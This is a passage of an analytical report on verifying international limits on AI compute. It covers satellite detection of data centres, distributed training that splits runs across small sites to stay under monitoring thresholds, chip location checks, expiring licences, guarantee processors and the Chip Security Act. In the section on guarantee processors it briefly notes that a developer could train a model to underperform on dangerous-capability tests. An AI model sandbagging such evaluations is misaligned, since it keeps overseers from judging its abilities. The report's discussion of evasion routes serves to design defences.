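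Most chips are easy to trace to an owner because a few companies buy most of them. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. But knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership largely from chip companies' revenue and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. The 660,000 H100-equivalents thought to have been smuggled into China are therefore probably listed under other owners or as having an unknown owner.

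Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of AI chips with a known location at 15 per cent, a figure that dates from November 2025. At that time, 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent across 86 sites for September 2026, and its *Methodology* gives 46 per cent for 3 December, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group without inspectors or legal powers, thus tripled the share in about a year, which suggests that most of the unlocated chips were in places nobody had yet looked.

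A treaty would need a much more complete count. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed US–Chinese agreement called Plan A, say that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Even if that is right, the remaining 1 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

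Governments may also have reasons not to declare all their chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand, and that they may refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. Even an honest government would find it hard to prove to a rival that its military sites held no significant undeclared compute.

### What gives a large site away

AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Together, these distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

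The cooling equipment also indicates how many chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and its fans, then calculates

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. In cases where Epoch AI had only another estimate to compare with, the model came within about 25 per cent of it.

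The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025 and two more by August 2026, when the site held about 81,000 H100-equivalents and had 170 MW of power for computing. Analysts could tell that buildings were in use from the blur of spinning fans and, in one case, the cars parked outside. They also had company disclosures and official announcements. Huawei was not trying to hide the site, and analysts would have less evidence about a secret project.

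Electricity records provide a separate clue, because a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high, steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A foreign inspector would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, whereas satellite images can be taken without permission. The two methods are most useful together, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

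*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding infrared images, news reports, social media posts, and the records of companies that supply specialised data-centre parts other than chips. Inspectors would then visit the suspicious sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats satellite images as one independent source among several.

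### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be before these methods fail. They call this the breaking point and compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What has a similar power demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other big data centres, cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
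| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Thousands of data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres that aren't hidden can mostly be found if they have at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but stands out because it has so much cooling equipment for its floor area. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is much harder to detect because its equipment looks like that of many other businesses. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and can't be distinguished from the outside.

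That figure rests on a single small study, as they acknowledge, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and the sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. A program with a high recognition rate can also raise many false alarms. If it examined a million buildings and mistook one in a thousand for a data centre, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 sites.

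The paper assesses only technical feasibility, so legal disputes or a state's refusal to admit inspectors could stop a search before technical limits do. It also leaves out consumer graphics chips and does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

Deliberate concealment makes a data centre of any size less likely to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They treat the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would be about as big as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which draws 824 MW according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. If a million chips are missing, they are much more likely to be spread over many sites than gathered in one.

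Earlier arms treaties made concealment a violation. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, counted ten treaty clauses that protect satellites and other national means of monitoring from interference, and seven that prohibit concealment. All were in bilateral treaties, including SALT I and START. Similar clauses in an AI agreement would let a state object to suspicious concealment before it could prove what was being hidden, though extending them to many countries would be new.

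### One model trained at many sites

Large training runs normally happen in one location because the chips have to combine their adjustments to the weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each copy of the model has to send about 200 gigabytes per step. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, of the kind used between servers, can carry that in four seconds. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection would take almost four and a half hours, so a run of 100,000 steps would need 50 years for the data exchange alone.

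Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites exchange compressed updates and combine them. If compression shrinks each update by a factor of c, traffic falls by a factor of H × c. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, is the best-known of these methods. A 2025 version sends parts of the model in turn while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that lets sites work at different speeds and keeps going when some of them fail.

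AI companies have commercial reasons to develop methods for training one model across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study of how 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, could train a single model and so avoid the limits of any local power grid. The methods will therefore probably improve even if nobody wants to evade a treaty.

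As of May 2026, the largest published run using a DiLoCo-type method was Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights trained over the internet. Participants compressed the updates they exchanged 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, after training on considerably less text. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute. Around 155 H100s in one place could have done it in 90 days. The run is strong evidence that the method works over the internet, but much weaker evidence that it works at the scale of frontier models. Ansari quotes a judgement that it is unclear how far such training can keep up with the leading models.

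### The cost in efficiency

Spreading a run over many sites wastes computation. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Barnett, built a simulator to estimate how much. It starts from the operations the chips perform and applies two discounts:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency × fit of model size

The main loss of efficiency comes from combining many copies of the model. Each copy learns from different text, so the copies diverge, and their average can be worse than any of them. Rahman compares a model's error to a landscape in which training moves downhill. If two copies have descended into parallel valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. In most of the runs Rahman simulated, this effect alone left between 15 and 90 per cent of the compute useful. The loss is smaller for larger models. Waiting longer between exchanges loses another 2 to 10 per cent,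 and compression about 1 per cent.

The other discount arises because each site normally has to hold a whole copy of the model. Small sites have too little memory for a very large model, so the developer keeps training a smaller one long after extra training text has stopped helping much. Splitting the model between sites avoids this but requires more communication, which causes other losses.

Rahman then assumed that no site exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which the Scher draft would begin monitoring, and that the sites had only home-quality internet connections. The table gives the cheapest hardware that would exceed three legal or proposed thresholds within about two years:

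| Threshold | Hardware cost | Compute of an equally good run at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher draft) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (European Union) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place, which a determined state or large company could afford. Scaling up from there to 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than 120 times as much but yields only about three times as much useful compute. Very small sites are therefore a serious problem for low thresholds at present, but a poor way to train the largest models.

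Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as today's best. The useful compute in the last row is only about as much as GPT-4's training used, so this conclusion depends on the developer also having the leading companies' current methods and data. The simulator's efficiency estimates come mostly from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and the largest scenarios extend them to up to 250 times more copies. Rahman generally assumed that performance would worsen beyond the tested range, but also assumed that the evader would have ample data, a long time to train, and sites that always finish together.

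### Replies to distributed training

A limit on memory would close one gap in the Scher draft, which defines a reportable cluster only by its computing speed. A site can stay below the speed limit and still have several times the memory of 16 H100s, so it can train a larger model. Rahman proposes that sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also be required to register. This would reduce the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. Ordinary research workstations would stay exempt.

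Governments could also lower the limit on computing speed, but Barnett points out that this would make monitoring more intrusive. The rules would eventually cover sites that satellites could not find if their owners failed to register them.

Rahman rated several measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
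| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Rahman advises against the last two. Capping internet speeds would burden everyone, and a small training site can generate less data traffic than an average American household's connection carries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents a more promising option, which is to limit the links between known clusters so that they could exchange enough data to answer users but not enough to train a model together. Ansari cites doubts about this too, because newer training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth of older ones.

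The other measures work better because a distributed run needs more chips, more buildings and more people. Hundreds of sites need staff to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of these workers could report the project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties resulting from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of chip export controls. These rewards have much less effect on people working for a foreign government. Financial investigators could look for unexplained purchases, and finding one site might reveal the others. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer methods allow training to continue after some sites are lost.

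Ansari also reports a more fundamental objection from a researcher named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. That is overstated for now, since frontier training still depends on specialised chips that few companies make. The objection would become more persuasive if ordinary computers could do the same work.

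### The smallest site that matters

The size of site that inspectors must find depends on the compute a forbidden run needs, the time available and the number of sites that share the work:

chips per site = chips needed at one site × extra cost of distribution / number of sites

An agreement affects the time available. Today, a very long run makes little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and software can overtake it. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest sensible run:

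T = 1 / (growth in chip efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending),

with each growth rate in logarithmic terms. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three as much as Rahman assumes, it would be about two years. A successful agreement would therefore make slow, small and inconspicuous runs more worthwhile, though a longer run also gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time.

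These are the numbers of H100s that one site would need at 40 per cent utilisation:

| Size of run | In 90 days | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 4,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 40,000 |

Satellites alone could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP even if every run took place at one site, since the sites would be well below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP looks enforceable if each run stays at one site, but spreading runs over many sites would make them much harder to detect. If 100 sites shared a two-year run at three times the cost, each would need only 1,200 H100s. The central estimate is that better software cuts the compute needed for the same capability tenfold in a year, which would reduce this to 120 per site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a site of that size has almost no distinctive outward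 sign.

Spreading a run over many sites helps anyone counting chips, because the 100 sites would need 120,000 H100s in total instead of 40,000. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres. If governments track all new chips from the factory, they have to search only for those already sold. But falling compute requirements weaken this approach too. In the example, 40,000 chips are 0.2 per cent of a stock of 20.2 million, and a year later 4,000 chips, or 0.02 per cent, would be enough.

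How many missing chips a state can tolerate depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which declared projects continue openly, so a covert project running on smuggled chips would fall behind. If all large sites had shut down, that project could be the most advanced in the world. A state that relies on denying chips to a rival can tolerate more hidden chips than it could under either kind of agreement, because it can keep its lead even if the rival has some hidden compute.

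Nuclear test-ban talks faced a similar choice in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections would make up for that. War on the Rocks describes the numbers they proposed as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than technical findings. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could make the same compromise by limiting only training runs too large to hide, but small hidden runs would become more dangerous as software improved.

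## Controls built into chips and their firmware

The seventh premise of the case for chip controls is that inspectors can check how owners use the chips they have declared. Finding a data centre isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show what the owner computes there. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could provide part of the check. These are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on or limit the chip's use. They might show a regulator roughly where a chip is, stop it from working without a licence, or produce evidence that a training run stayed below an agreed size.

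### Why hardware control depends on software security

Most of these mechanisms consist largely of firmware. An owner who could replace the firmware could remove the rule with it. The mechanisms therefore rely on security features that chipmakers developed mainly for other purposes, such as protecting customers' data:

- A private key is a secret number stored in the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed a message and that nobody has altered it. If the message describes the chip's own state, such as its firmware version, the process is called attestation.
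- Secure boot makes the chip check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and refuse to start with anything else.
- Rollback protection is a counter that can only go up. It stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacked the rule.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 already has secure boot and rollback protection. Even with these protections, a rule in firmware is only as reliable as Nvidia's code and the secrecy of the key Nvidia uses to sign it.

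A capable attacker with physical access to the chips may be able to subvert any of these mechanisms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore treats firmware controls as a way to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. Ansari argues that the realistic standard is to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Checking location by signal delay

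A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its private key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

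Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Johor, and a landmark server is in neighbouring Singapore. If the chip replies within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of the server, or within 300 if the signal is cautiously assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum rather than in fibre. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds.

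An owner can delay a chip's reply to a location check but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that delay only widens the area where the chip might be, and that a suspiciously wide area would alert a regulator. GPS is less suitable because its signals are easier to fake and often don't reach inside data centres.

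Ordinary networks also add delay because cables take indirect routes and routers take time to process data. Accuracy therefore depends on having landmarks nearby. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that locations can be measured to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring buildings. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Ansari cites a proposal for several dozen, which would cost less than $1 million over several years.

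The check locates the private key rather than the chip, so it relies on the key never leaving the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for as three separate things to verify. A GPU in Johor would pass the location check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

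### Licences that expire

Petrie's proposal, called offline licensing, would stop a chip from working unless it had a current licence. The chip would need no live connection to the regulator:

1. The owner applies for a licence for a particular chip, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor.
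3. The chip checks the signature and its own identity number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before, which prevents the owner from using a licence twice.
4. The chip counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it halts until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an AI chip, the licence would last about a week.

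The chip has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and Petrie estimates that an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence took one bit and a chip had 100 spare bits, licences would have to last 18 days on average to cover five years. Longer licences save memory but let a stolen or smuggled chip run for longer.

A licence shows only that a regulator approved the chip's owner. It does not limit what the chip computes, because Petrie wanted the simplest design that could switch a chip on or off. The scheme relies on the chip's counter and on the regulator keeping its signing key secret. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group. In an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, both governments might have to sign each licence, but then either could halt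 the other's chips by refusing.

Later designs would build the licence check into the silicon. Ansari describes one by Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors.

### Guarantees that reveal little else

An international agreement would need evidence about what chips compute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and observe the data and instructions passing between them. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

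To show that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip. The processors would combine their counts in encrypted form and sign one statement that the total was below the limit. A foreign government could check the signature without learning the exact total, the model's design or the training data.

The same hardware could enforce rules. It could stop a training run at an agreed limit, or if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could run them. Encryption would address the copying problem better than any compute threshold, but it wouldn't affect models whose weights are already public.

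The guarantee processor can't verify some facts. For example, it can't determine whether someone using a model to find security flaws in a program wants to repair or exploit them. A test score can also mislead if the developer trained the model to underperform, and Petrie and colleagues think this is very hard to rule out while keeping the training private.

Everyone involved would have to trust the design, the enclosure and the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them in detail. If a cheat slipped n altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

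1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

The sample would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 were altered, and a 96 per cent chance if 3,200 were, which is the number of H100s that could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. But stealing a protected model might take only one altered device, which the sample would catch 0.1 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a much better defence against a large secret training run than against theft of a model's weights.

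### Checking a training run from its records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes checking training runs after they happen. The firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. Inspectors could work with a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights but does not reveal them. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

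Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to the transcript of a declared training run. To test whether a transcript is genuine, they would start from one saved version of the model, repeat a stretch of training and check whether it produced the next saved version. If it did, they could calculate how much compute the run used and check whether its data or methods broke a rule. A snapshot that matched no transcript would suggest an undeclared run.

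Inspectors would need to check only a small share of a site's chips to detect a large violation. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run used 3,200 of them. If every chip in the run kept a snapshot, inspecting 93 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. If the run used only 400 chips and took two years, inspectors would need to check about 750 for the same chance.

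The repeated training can be small too. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 32 H100s for 90 days. Choosing where to do it is harder, because the inspectors' computers would have to handle the developer's data and weights. Shavit wants both sides to agree on a neutral cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Purely mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the run would remove the need for a neutral cluster, but they are far too slow for training at this scale.

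The method also depends on the firmware recording snapshots accurately and on inspectors knowing about all the chips. No one has established how to make the comparison both efficient and secure against a forged transcript, and Shavit leaves this problem for further research.

### Chips already sold

The mechanisms differ in how soon they could work and whether they could cover existing chips. The ratings in the table are Ansari's:

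| Mechanism | Chips already sold | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Yes, if they have a secure key and the owner installs the software | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Expiring licence | Perhaps, through a firmware update | Needs research and development |
| Guarantee processor | Perhaps, in a simpler version added to existing servers | Needs research and development |
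| Training records | Only those with suitable security features | Needs research and development |

Petrie was more optimistic about licences, estimating in 2024 that a basic version could be ready in six months and in use within a year. But Petrie was assessing a version that would deter owners who lack the equipment to alter thousands of chips, whereas Ansari asks for a system that could withstand a state.

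Chip owners also have to install the update. Petrie suggests making this a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives work on a legitimate cloud company, but someone holding smuggled chips has good reason to keep the old firmware. Licences would therefore do little to restrict the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that smugglers have probably already brought into China.

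New hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the new features, or five and a half to eight years in total. If better software cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, a run that takes 3,200 H100s today would fit on a single chip before then, and the new chips would arrive too late to contain that ability. They could still be used to govern the largest runs of their own time, which is all that Petrie and colleagues expect of them.

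### Monitoring from outside

Inspectors can avoid relying on a chipmaker's firmware by measuring what goes into and out of a server. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sites where inspectors would monitor power use and network traffic with their own instruments, and tamper-proof cameras would show that nobody had moved or rewired anything. This could cover older chips, and Huawei's as well as Nvidia's. Inspectors would have to trust their sensors, and the owner would have to let them in. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification mechanisms inside the chips.

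Outside measurements give only indirect evidence of what a chip is computing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power, network traffic and memory use. But those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who try to disguise their work. Even with 95 per cent accuracy, a classifier would produce many false alarms if few jobs were forbidden. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden and the classifier correctly identified 95 per cent of both forbidden and permitted jobs, it would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones.

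Telling training from inference is harder than telling AI from other computing. Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication, and serving a big mixture-of-experts model creates heavy traffic between chips, as training does. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further because the model generates many answers during training, just as it does for customers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the links between clusters, which would make it less important to distinguish training from inference. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to anything outside. If each chip wrote 6,800 tokens per second, about what DeepSeek achieved on Huawei's 950DT, the group would produce roughly 3.5 megabytes of text per second. At that speed, it would take 16 hours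 to send the 200 gigabytes of adjustments from one training step of a model with 100 billion weights.

However, the 146-fold compression that the Covenant-72B project used would cut the same exchange to less than seven minutes, and low-communication methods exchange data only after many training steps. A bandwidth limit would still slow a forbidden training run, but inspectors could no longer assume that it would prevent one.

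If inspectors can't establish what a site is doing, the fallback is to turn it off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because every chip would be in a monitored facility, where the operator could cut the power to all of them from a single point. A shutdown also stops any permitted work the chips could have done, so better verification mainly lets states keep more of their data centres running.

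### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already sells chips that can take part in a basic location check. Its Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their servers to collect GPU data and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. Before the launch, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

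At first customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's software for monitoring where its AI chips are running. Jacobs considered the software unlikely to hinder smuggling because it was optional (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at neoclouds outside the United States, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, specialise in renting out AI chips. They would use the software to show American export officials which chips they hold and where.

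The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 1 per cent of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2025 and was expected to sell in 2026. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery, but has not announced a starting date for the requirement or penalties for ignoring it.

The software runs on Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but TecnoAndroid reports that cryptographic attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For Hopper chips, an official has to trust the customer's own server more.

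### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would require such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties proposed a companion bill in the House. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, exporters would also have to report any diversion or tampering they learned of, and officials would study stronger mechanisms.

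The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. It had not become law by 5 December. Eastland says the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is broader than the original wording. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies could instead use periodic on-site audits, for example at data centres with no internet connection.

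Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that the chip industry's trade association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That claim is hard to defend for a rough location check, given Nvidia's own product. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, also says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could build location tracking into its chips, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (2026). The objection is stronger against the stricter bill that Foster plans for early 2027, under which a chip would need a valid licence to run.

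Townhall's article, by a former congressman, also makes a commercial argument, that customers might avoid chips that report to Washington. When Congress put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. But location checks could also open markets. AI Frontiers points out that they might make American officials more willing to approve sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling.

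### Backdoors, privacy and the power to switch chips off

In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in its H20 chip. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. Critics in the United States compare location checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government scheme to give officials access to encrypted communications.

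Supporters answer that a location check gives nobody access to the data on a chip. The CAIS Action Fund adds that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch, or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. This is a good defence of location checks but not of expiring licences, which are kill switches by design, however openly the manufacturer describes them.

China would also want proof that the published design is the one in the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats this as a serious concern, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. It suggests open designs that experts from both sides review line by line. If review is not enough, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. A backdoor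 in one would then be useless without the same backdoor in the other. This would raise costs, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

Privacy depends on how much data the software collects. The delay measurement reveals only a rough location. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy the GPUs are, how they use memory and how much power they draw. Nvidia could learn something about a customer's business from any of these. A regulator that wanted only to detect smuggling could require the delay measurement and leave the rest optional.

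The hardest objection is that these controls concentrate power. Whoever controls the licences for most of the world's AI chips could shut down AI in hospitals and banks as well as in weapons programmes, and a fault or a stolen key could have the same effect. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown for this reason, even if the engineering works. Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve any change to the rules and would guarantee some uses permanently. They would also keep the enclosure's self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

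Sharing control makes abuse harder but lets a single member block a necessary change. If licences needed every member's signature, a dispute could shut down chips everywhere, but if they continued by default, a state that broke the agreement could keep its chips running by blocking the decision to stop them. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing some without the mechanism. A firmware rule can therefore constrain a country that imports its chips much more than one that makes its own.

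## What an international agreement would have to combine

An agreement between major powers would have to combine firmware rules with other measures, so that each covers gaps in the others. The states able to break the agreement would also have to accept these measures. Their participation is the eighth premise of the case for chip controls.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

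### The parts of the draft

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body that does the daily work. Other states could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. States would update a register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, since someone might repair it. Under the draft's timetable,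 states would register clusters near the size limit only in the second year, despite the 120-day deadline.

Inspectors would track each new chip from the factories that make memory and logic dies, through packaging and assembly, to a declared site. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent. Members would normally sell neither chips nor machines to non-members.

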